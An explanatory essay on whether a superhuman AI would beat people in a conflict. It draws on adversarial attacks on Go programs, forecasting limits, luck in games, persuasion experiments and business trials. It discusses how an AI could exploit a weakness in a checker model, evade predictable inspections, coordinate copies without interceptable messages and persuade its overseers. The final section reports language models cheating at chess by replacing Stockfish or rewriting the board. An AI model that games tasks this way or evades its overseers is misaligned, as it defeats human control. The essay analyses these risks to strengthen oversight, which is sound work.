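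An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing trained to make one particular opponent blunder, rather than to play well in general. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes two such policies trained against KataGo.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, while the attacking program learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. When the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply, whereas Stockfish would have assumed the strongest reply. The researchers could run any position through the network but didn't look at its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker began to win, because a program that loses every game has little to learn from.

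The first policy won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo would pass while it was behind on points under the rules in use. The policy won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network with no search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues say they had turned off KataGo's features for human-style play and that it lost under rules it had trained on, in reply to suspicions that it was following a human custom of passing once the result is clear. When they stopped KataGo from passing while there was still something to play for, the policy lost all 1,000 of its next games.

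The second policy doesn't rely on a technicality. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounds it. KataGo could easily save the ring but doesn't detect the threat. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until very late in the game, often until one move before the capture. In example games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker beat KataGo playing without search by more than 100 points.

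Letting KataGo search doesn't solve the problem. When it examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Searching more than about 600 positions didn't help the attacker either, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

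Human amateurs beat the attacker easily. A rating based only on its games with KataGo would place it more than 600 points above KataGo, but one based on its games with people would place it far below KataGo. No single rating can describe such a player, just as none can rank rock, paper and scissors. The attacker is also a counterexample to the chess argument's assumption that a better player is better against everybody.

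Kellin Pelrine, the research team's Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. He then used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players used the same strategy against several other leading programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code isn't public. So people may be able to find a weakness in a system they can study and use it against one whose code is private.

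### Three defences that failed

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go AIs and found new attacks that beat them all. Yet the ring attack should have been easy to fix once KataGo's developer knew about it, since a novice needs only a short explanation to avoid it.

The first defence was to train KataGo on examples of the attack. From December 2022, a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, began from positions where the attack was already under way. This worked against the original attacker, which lost all 50 of its games against one of the retrained versions. But researchers then trained the attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the computing that had gone into that program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the win rate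 against KataGo's December 2023 network as 65% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536.

The developer added examples of the newer attacks, and the researchers trained another attacker, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. An attack exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is still superhuman.

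For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo could beat every attacker it had trained against. But the final attacker, trained with 26% as much computing as the final KataGo, could beat it 90% of the time, and still won 42% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. An attacker trained separately, with less than 5% as much computing as KataGo, won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096, so the nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat.

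The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an attacker trained against it, which counts against the developer's explanation. The researchers now suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that keeps steering it towards rings.

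The new attacks differ in the size of the ring and in what lies inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, because anyone who understands why one ring is in danger can recognise another. KataGo seems to have learned about particular rings instead of the general rule. The defender therefore has to prepare for every version of the attack, because the attacker needs only one that the defender hasn't seen. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that ways of generating many different attacks with less computing might eventually produce a secure program.

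Wang and colleagues used interpretability methods to compare KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to the network's 25th layer, but at the 26th a few groups of neurons behaved very differently. Training KataGo on the attack changed its activations in much the same places. These results probably show roughly where the network goes wrong, but not why, or how to make it judge every ring correctly.

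It isn't clear how vulnerable KataGo is today. Its training has continued since May 2024, and its latest major release supports transformers, though the third experiment suggests that transformers alone won't remove the weakness. Reports of Shin's two wins in 2026 describe him protecting his lead and don't mention a ring, so his victory is evidence about the value of a head start rather than about this weakness.

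### What the attackers had that a player doesn't

Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had found the ring attack. Finding it took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics chip, spread across many chips, which was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker could lose as many games as necessary, KataGo never learned from them, and the researchers could check what it would do in any position.

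A developer has similar access to its own AI system before release, and can freeze a copy and search millions of situations for ones in which the copy fails. The Go result is encouraging for overseers because it shows that a system far better than people on average may still have weaknesses that a weaker program can find and a person can learn to use. But some language models seem to detect when they are being tested, which KataGo had no way of doing.

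People who discover a conflict only after it has started would be in a much worse position. They might get only one attempt, against a system that changes its behaviour once it detects an attack. Without a copy to practise on, they would have to find the weakness by reasoning alone, which Go players failed to do for years.

The same weaknesses could also work against people. An overseer may rely on a trusted AI system to check a stronger one's work. If the stronger system could study a fixed copy of the checker, it might find the equivalent of a ring, and the checker could rate the work as almost certainly fine until it was too late. A developer can make such an attack harder by limiting the system's queries to the checker. But attacks learned on one Go program sometimes worked on another without further training. The original attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a program it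 had never played before. Even a success rate that low could be serious if the attacker were trying to get past a safety check.

### Blocked positions

People can see some of a strong program's weaknesses without searching for an attack. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, the source of the blocked position that Stockfish scored as winning, also describes a puzzle that the post's author and a friend judged a draw after long thought. Stockfish's evaluation differed, but when they played through its suggested moves, they found that the position was a draw. One side had a *fortress*, an arrangement of pieces that the other side can't break through even with extra material. Beginners can recognise simple fortresses. According to the post, Leela's neural network does no better on these positions than Stockfish.

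Stockfish's developers know about this weakness, and a commenter on the post doubts that it would be hard to fix. But fortresses are rare in the games the developers use to test changes, so code to detect them has historically added too little strength to justify making the program more complicated. An AI company that judges its models by average performance could leave a rare but dangerous fault in place for the same reason.

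Knowing about the weakness doesn't make Stockfish easy to beat. A human first has to reach a fortress against an opponent that is better at almost everything else, and even then the result is usually only a draw. In the forum discussion of Nakamura's matches, a player rated about 2080 online says he tried something similar against Leela at rook odds. In the games he posted, he locked the position with pawns and moved his king or a knight back and forth until the game was drawn. Over 14 games, he drew five and lost nine. Some of these draws may have had little to do with a fortress, since Leela readily accepts a repetition when it is still far behind. According to the post on Stockfish, an AI system could have gaps that are obvious to people and still defeat them.

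Overseers sometimes need only a draw. If the aim is to stop a system from copying itself to another computer, they succeed as long as every attempt fails. A player with a fortress can hold a draw without predicting the stronger side's moves, because none of them break through. On a chessboard, the player can be sure of this because the rules define every move the pieces can make.

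## Does better thinking still win when the world is unpredictable?

A chess player defending a fortress knows every move the opponent can make. Chess also has no luck, so each move has a known result. Someone planning to take over a country, or to stop an AI system from doing so, would have to forecast markets, elections and the reactions of millions of people. If nobody can forecast these far ahead, planning further ahead than an opponent may be worth much less than it is in chess.

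### People with AI tools of their own

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued on these grounds that chess is a poor guide to a conflict between people and AI. They expect AI to overtake people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. For the sake of argument, they also assume that somebody will build a powerful system with long-term goals.

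Barak and Edelman argue that people can test a bridge design or a program soon after it is finished, but can't judge a company's ten-year strategy until much of the ten years has passed. The further ahead a strategy reaches, the more its result depends on chance and on what other people do, so thinking harder about it helps less. AI should therefore have its greatest advantage in short-term work, which people can give to AI systems without giving them long-term goals. An AI system that tried to take over would face people equipped with such tools, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it would have an overwhelming advantage over them.

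Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to win customers. The human chief executive can understand the reason and check whether the customers arrive. An AI chief executive might instead follow a strategy like a deep queen sacrifice, which nobody can justify except by listing a huge number of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies would pay off outside games. A 20-step plan has only a 12% chance of going as foreseen if each step has a 90% chance.

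They also doubt that training will easily produce long-range planners. A system that receives a reward only at the end of a task learns nothing from attempts that never get there. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.6% survive a hundred. When they wrote, training by reward had worked mainly in games. But this obstacle shrinks quickly as systems improve. With a 0.1% chance of a dead end at each step, about 90% of attempts survive a hundred steps. Developers can also reward progress along the way.

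A commenter on the essay objects that an AI system needs only one elaborate strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all of them. The objection is fair but incomplete, because a system that can't predict which strategy will work may not get to try many.

A bigger gap in the argument is that some dangerous actions don't require long-range forecasts. Breaking into a computer system may take only hours or days, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking. They suggest that people could use AI to write software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't succeed, which would also protect against human criminals. But this defense depends on people securing enough systems in time, and the unpredictability of the world has no bearing on whether they would.

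### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence is less of an advantage in long-term decisions. As evidence, they use figures from a paper by Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests. The table shows most of the occupations they list. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and someone one standard deviation above average typically scores higher than about 84% of people.

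| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
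| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leading a large organisation depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average. In fact, the heads of the largest companies scored lower than doctors but earned three times as much.

The figures are good evidence that a man could reach the top of Swedish business or politics without an exceptional score. They don't show that a higher score wouldn't have helped him once he got there, because they don't compare successful leaders with unsuccessful ones. Companies may choose leaders for their confidence or contacts, and many high scorers may prefer medicine. Among chief executives, the average score also rises with company size. Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range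 ones, so by their argument the average should fall as companies get larger, or at least not rise.

It's also unclear which jobs have the longest horizons. Another commenter on the essay points out that many companies worry mostly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. In mathematics, by contrast, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work.

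All the scores also come from people. The average chief executive and the average doctor differ by less than one standard deviation, so we can infer almost nothing from these figures about a system far outside the human range.

### How much further can a better forecaster see?

Barak and Edelman's claim about foresight has a simple mathematical basis. Suppose you measure the present state of something with an error e, and the error in your forecast doubles at every step. After n steps it is e × 2ⁿ. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some limit L, you can forecast

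n = log₂(L / e)

steps ahead. If your first error is one-sixteenth of the limit, the forecast lasts four steps. A measurement a thousand times more accurate adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, so the forecast lasts 14. Making the measurement a thousand times better again adds only another ten.

A chess player doesn't face measurement error, because the board shows the exact position. Outside chess, a smarter forecaster can make better use of the measurements but can't recover information that nobody measured.

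For weather, even the formula overstates how much better measurements help. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that very small errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based simulations, much faster than large ones. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time than the one before. If the first halving of the error added two days, the second one day, the third half a day, and so on, the total gain could never exceed four days. Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect, and they have long put the limit for forecasting the weather on a particular day at roughly two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that starting measurements ten times more accurate than today's would make forecasts outside the tropics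 useful for about 15 days.

AI has improved weather forecasts within this limit. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that AI models beat the best physics-based models on many measures while using far less computing. Forecasters often call a forecast useful as long as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions stays above 0.6. By this standard, the version of the AI model Pangu-Weather that forecasts in one-day steps is useful for 9.3 days.

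Forecasts beyond two weeks are possible, but they are much vaguer. In December 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) introduced an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead, described in *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). The model is about as good as the centre's physics-based system from the second week to the sixth, and it predicts part of a slow-moving pattern of tropical weather for about eight days longer. Four weeks before Christmas week, it forecast that most of Europe would probably be about 1°C warmer than usual that week. The centre presents this as a shift in the odds and says that most of the information in the starting measurements is lost after about two weeks.

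However, past estimates of the limits of forecasting give reason for caution about new ones. One held that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records, but current AI models use about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think that leaving out detail is a major reason for this success. When they ran a version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward an hour at a time, its forecasts were useful for only two days. They also trained networks on an artificial system with eight slow quantities and 256 fast ones. A network given only the slow quantities, at longer intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. It had learned the average effect of the fast quantities without reproducing their rapidly growing errors. Similarly, a planner might forecast an election from polls without modelling every voter.

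Vonich and Hakim tested whether better starting conditions could extend forecasts beyond two weeks. They adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until GraphCast, an AI model, matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of 61 forecasts, fitted to 32 days of weather, stayed useful for 27.5 days. But they could find these starting conditions only by using weather that had already happened. When they gave the same conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. AI models also tend to lack the rapid growth of small errors, so such errors may spoil forecasts of the real atmosphere sooner than they do in GraphCast.

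Nobody has measured how quickly errors in predictions about politics or business double. Barak and Edelman acknowledge using "chaotic" loosely. Demographers can estimate fairly well how many 40-year-olds a country will have in 20 years, because most of them are already alive, but a share price may be hard to predict an hour ahead.

Foresight is also still useful when it reaches only a short way ahead. In chess too, the computing needed to look further ahead grows quickly. With 30 legal moves on each turn, a player who examines every line needs about a thousand times as much computing to see two half-moves further. Yet a single extra half-move is enough to avoid Légal's trap. An army that can see a storm coming two days before its enemy does has an advantage, even if neither can forecast next month's weather.

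### Steering instead of forecasting

A planner may not need a long forecast if it can keep correcting its course. If a pole standing on end starts 1 mm off centre and its lean doubles every tenth of a second, it will be more than a metre off after one second unless someone corrects it, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

Now suppose someone looks at the pole before each doubling, estimates its lean and pushes it back by that amount. If the estimate is never wrong by more than 1 mm, each push leaves at most 1 mm of lean, which doubles to at most 2 mm before the next push. They can keep the pole within 2 mm of the centre indefinitely, even though they couldn't have forecast where it would be a second later if they had left it alone.

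An AI system could pursue a long-term goal without a ten-year plan by taking one useful step, looking at the result and choosing the next. This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, because the short-term skills in which they expect AI to excel would also serve long-term goals. They can reply that an opponent who proceeds in short steps is easier to understand than one who follows a complex long-term strategy.

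Steering also takes more than intelligence. The person with the pole needs to see it clearly, be strong enough to move it and be free to keep pushing. Every push by an AI system gives its overseers another chance to notice, and they can use their own tools to push back. Speed would help the AI system. If errors doubled every tenth of a second, an AI system that could observe and act that often would have its errors double only once between corrections, while overseers who needed a whole second would have theirs double ten times.

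### Luck and repeated contests

Even a far better player can lose a game that depends on luck. In *Measuring skill and chance in games*, the economists Peter Duersch, Marco Lambrecht and Jörg Oechssler found a way to compare how much games depend on luck. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), they used results from more than four million online games of chess, poker and the German card game skat to give players Elo-like ratings. Where skill matters a lot, the better players keep winning and the ratings spread widely. The Elo formula then gives the chance that a player one standard deviation better than an opponent will win.

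For chess, the standard deviation is a little over 170 points, so this chance is about 73%. It is about 83% for Go and 54% for backgammon. *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (Lambrecht, 2020) used the same method and found 53.3% for ordinary two-player matches of Texas Hold'em. In a faster version, where players start with a third as many chips, it was only 50.8%.

To simulate a game of half skill and half luck, the economists replaced every second chess result with a coin toss. The standard deviation fell to 45. Poker and skat were both at 30 or below, so by this measure luck matters more than skill in both.

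A small advantage can still decide a contest if it is long enough. A backgammon player who wins 53.6% of single games has about a 60% chance of winning most of 11 games, 77% for 101 games and 99% for 1,001. Heidelberg University gives a similar figure for poker, 75% after about a hundred games. An AI system that made thousands of investments, each slightly better than its competitors', could therefore make a lot of money even in a market that nobody can forecast well.

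This works only if the stronger side can lose some games and keep playing. If a single loss would get an AI system shut down, it has to win every time, and a player who wins 53.6% of games has only a 0.2% chance of winning ten in a row. But if nobody notices the system's failures, it can keep trying, and with a 1% chance of success per attempt, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. Overseers can therefore greatly improve their chances by making sure they notice and respond to failed attempts.

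The ratings are a limited measure of skill because they compare people only with one another. Most adults play noughts and crosses equally well, so their ratings would hardly differ, even though the game involves no luck. In Lambrecht's data, ratings varied slightly less at high stakes than at medium ones. He suggests that the more confident and experienced players who choose high stakes may all be closer to the best possible play.

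A narrow spread could also mean that everybody plays badly. People may be much further from perfect play in politics or war than in chess, because chess players can play thousands of games and soon find out what they did wrong, while a general may fight only one major war. If so, a better thinker could have a large advantage even in an unpredictable contest. Go makes this plausible, since professionals hardly improved for decades until they could learn from superhuman programs, and people may have even more room to improve where they get less practice. But Go has no luck to limit what a better player can gain, so it doesn't show how much room remains in politics or war.

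### Protection by coin toss

In some contests the weaker side can protect itself by being unpredictable. In matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the choices are the same and loses one if they differ. Anyone who can predict the other player's choices will win every round. But if you choose by tossing a fair coin, the other player will match you half the time on average, however intelligent they are, so your expected score is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

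It is less obvious whether this still works when a player with a small memory has to play the same opponent forever. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath 1991, final version 1993) studies zero-sum games between simple machines, each with a fixed number of internal states. A machine's state determines its move, and its state and the opponent's move determine its next state. The players may choose their machines at random before the game, but the machines then follow fixed rules. The score is the average over infinitely many rounds.

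Suppose the weaker player has n states and the stronger has Q(n), which is at least n. Ben-Porath proved that if

ln Q(n) / n → 0 as n grows

then the average score that each side can secure approaches the value of a single round, which is what each side could secure by choosing its move at random with the best probabilities. In matching pennies, that value is 0. The condition holds if the stronger player has n² states, or n¹⁰⁰, so even a huge advantage in memory eventually becomes worthless.

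Before the game, the weaker player tosses a coin 1,000 times and builds a machine with 1,000 states that plays the resulting list over and over. Suppose the opponent has a million states. Starting from any one of them, the opponent's guesses in the next 1,000 rounds depend only on what it has already seen, so each has a 50% chance of matching the next toss. Its chance of getting at least 600 right is about 1 in 7 billion. Adding up this chance for all million starting states gives at most about a 1 in 7,000 chance that the list lets the opponent reach 600 from even one of them. With any other list, the opponent gets fewer than 60% right in every pass through the list, however long the game lasts.

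The opponent can't learn the list, even though it repeats, because it would have to store 1,000 tosses. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists, and a machine that responds correctly to each of them needs a different state for each. A million states can store only about 20 tosses. The weaker player needs far fewer states because its list is built into its rules and it only has to keep track of its place.

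Ben-Porath also proved that the protection fails against a large enough opponent, which first identifies the machine it is facing and then plays the best reply to every move. Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, located the threshold more exactly. An opponent needs roughly 2ᵏ states to predict a player with k states almost perfectly in matching pennies. Once k is large, it wins nearly every round with 2.001ᵏ states and does almost as well with 1.999ᵏ.

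These results apply to a simple game in which the weaker player already knows the right probabilities. Ben-Porath limits how complicated a strategy can be, but not how hard a player can think before choosing it. In chess, finding a good strategy is the hard part, and a player who chose legal moves by tossing coins would lose quickly. A single round can also favour the stronger side, and then the best random strategy only keeps the weaker player from doing even worse.

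The method is more useful for inspections. Suppose overseers can check only 5% of an AI system's outputs, and the system needs 20 harmful ones to carry out a plan. If they check every twentieth output, the system can learn the pattern and avoid every inspection. If they choose at random, there is only a 36% chance that all 20 escape inspection. The overseers still have to recognise a harmful output when they see it.

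### Would the assistants be on people's side?

Barak and Edelman's argument also depends on people having AI tools they can trust. They suggest that developers might extract useful short-term parts from a system with long-term goals, much as researchers already extract representations from trained networks. They add that a good solution is often easier to check than to find, so a safe assistant could be nearly as useful as the dangerous system. But an assistant made from parts of that system could inherit its faults, including whatever made it dangerous.

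Even assistants with no goals of their own could fail at the same time if they make the same mistakes. Buying them from different developers would help only to the extent that their training differed. Barak and Edelman accept that training on short tasks could accidentally produce a system with long-term goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving a long-term planner the right goals.

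Copies of a hostile system might also coordinate better than the people opposing them. Governments and companies have competing interests, and their leaders spend part of their time bargaining with allies and guarding against rivals on their own side. Many copies of one AI system could share a goal from the start and predict one another's choices by asking what they would do themselves, so they might not need to exchange messages that overseers could intercept. But copies with different instructions or information can reach different decisions. Copies also share weaknesses, so an attack that worked on one, like the ring attack on KataGo, would probably work on the others.

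Random inspections can fail for the same reason. If overseers ask an AI assistant to pick the outputs to check, a rival that is a copy of the assistant may be able to guess its choices. Rolling dice to choose the outputs would avoid this.

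## How have AI systems done in contests less tidy than chess?

Chess players take turns, see the whole board, have no allies to bargain with and play by rules that stay the same throughout the game. People in a conflict with an AI system couldn't count on any of these conditions. The evidence about these less tidy contests is patchier than the evidence from chess, and it comes from other games, experiments on persuasion, small business trials and one serious security incident.

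### Hidden cards, fast battles and allies

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so the right bet with a strong hand depends on how often a player makes the same bet with a weak one. Suppose the pot holds $100 and you bet another $100. Your opponent pays $100 to call, and wins $200 if you are bluffing. If one in three of your bets is a bluff, calling gains

1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0

on average, so your opponent does no better by calling than by folding. A program can approximate the right frequencies for a whole game by playing against itself and gradually favouring the choices that would have won more.

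Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, used this approach in January 2017 to beat four leading professionals at two-player Texas Hold'em. They played 120,000 hands, and the organisers dealt the same cards twice with the sides swapped to cancel much of the luck. Two years later its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables. Both matches suited the programs because players started every hand with the same number of chips and couldn't make deals with each other, and the programs could practise on as many hands as their computers could deal. A supercomputer also patched Libratus overnight in the places where the professionals had been probing for weaknesses.

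In the video game StarCraft II, players command armies in real time on a map that is mostly hidden. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in matches shown in January 2019. But it could view all visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around, and in battle it gave bursts of commands too fast and precise for a person to match. One of the professionals then beat a version that had to use the camera. Later that year, a version with stricter limits on what it saw and how fast it acted ranked above 99.8% of active players. AlphaStar was very good at the game, but its first wins reflected speed as well as good planning.

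Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but they don't have to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. The turns were short, the players negotiated only by text, and they didn't know that one of them was a program. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero won mainly through better tactics, and that people were still better at persuading and deceiving.

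Each of these programs could play only one game. General-purpose language models were less impressive at first. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day contest between nine models. OpenAI's o3 won by playing most consistently, but most of the models struggled with bluffing, position (the advantage of betting later than an opponent) and basic arithmetic. One tournament is weak evidence about which model is best, because luck matters so much in poker.

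In early 2026 Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle added poker and Werewolf to their Game Arena, which already had chess. In Werewolf, players have to work out from conversation who is secretly on the other side. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* says the poker contest is meant to test how models handle risk when they have to infer their opponents' hands. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings in all three games. This suggests that some of the skill is general, since the games have little in common.

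*MindGames* (2026) describes a similar competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with games that require players to judge what others know and intend. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Lanctot (2026) combines ten games into one ranking, weighted so that games that finish quickly don't dominate it, and warns that the results of a single test become outdated as models change. Rankings like these compare models only with one another, so, as with Stockfish's rating, first place doesn't show how a model would do against a strong human.

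### Fourteen minutes of argument

An AI system that could persuade its overseer wouldn't need to outplay them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading language models with several groups of human persuaders. Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. From the change in their ratings, the researchers subtracted the change among people who had only chatted with a model about something neutral.

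| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then used about 54% more checkable claims, but their results improved only slightly, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

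The AI did lose its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed minds more, and the total number of claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. People were also very poor at telling when a persuader had made things up.

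Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound may not predict larger donations. When Hackenburg's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

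### Eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a method closer to what people fear from an everyday chatbot. They divided 3,160 people at random into three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

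They attribute the difference to the fact that a chatbot can't force anyone to talk about politics. In Hackenburg's experiments, people had agreed to discuss a policy and did so for 15 minutes. A chatbot that can argue only when the subject comes up has far fewer chances to do so, and the user's attention is on something else.

Secrecy probably wasn't the problem. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI tried to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by 9.1 points on average. It fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts, and a remark slipped into an answer about something else has little room for facts.

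An AI model has secretly persuaded people who were already looking for an argument. Linch recounts an experiment by Zurich researchers on a Reddit forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. Accounts run by the model, some posing as abuse victims or counsellors, changed minds more successfully than about 98% of users. The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part, and the experiment drew heavy criticism.

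In politics, most voters don't engage with the AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% of them replied. At that rate, texting 100,000 voters would bring 1,700 replies, and even if the chatbot won over one in seven of the people who replied, it would gain only about 240 votes. Tadepalli also reports that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising and did badly, but this is weaker evidence, because advertisements can't respond to voters and many other things affect an election.

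Unlike these voters, an overseer has the job of reading an AI system's reports and judging its reasons, so the system gets the attention that most political chatbots lack. The overseer can also try to limit the system's influence by requiring short answers and waiting between them, but a mild limit might not be enough. In *Just the Facts*, asking the AI to be brief halved how much it wrote without detectably weakening its effect.

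### Forecasts, a shop and a trading contest

In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It used a version of the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If you give an event a 70% chance and it happens, your score is 0.3², or 0.09. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. GPT-4.5 was already old when the comparison appeared, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do.

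Running a business requires forecasts too, but also hundreds of small decisions whose effects add up. In spring 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model found suppliers for unusual requests, but the shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Newer models with better tools did much better in a second trial, although staff could still talk them into bad deals.

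That autumn, the research company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts. After about two weeks, two were ahead and four had lost money. GPT-5 had lost more than 60%. Each model had only one account and the contest was short, so the order could have been very different a month later. Neither the shop nor the trading contest included people doing the same job under the same conditions, so neither directly measures an advantage over humans.

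### Changing the board

The players in all of these contests at least tried to follow the rules. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI abilities, told several language models to beat Stockfish at chess, which none of them could do fairly. The models played on a computer where they could also run commands. Some ran a second copy of Stockfish for advice, replaced the opponent, or rewrote the position on the board.

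According to figures Palisade gave to *Time* magazine, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, without any encouragement. o1-preview won by cheating in 6%. Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that the later release version of o1 didn't cheat on its own. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never cheated until the researchers described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion, after which they did so more than two-thirds of the time. Klein also noticed a flaw in one position the models put on the board. It was a draw, because White's king could take the queen.

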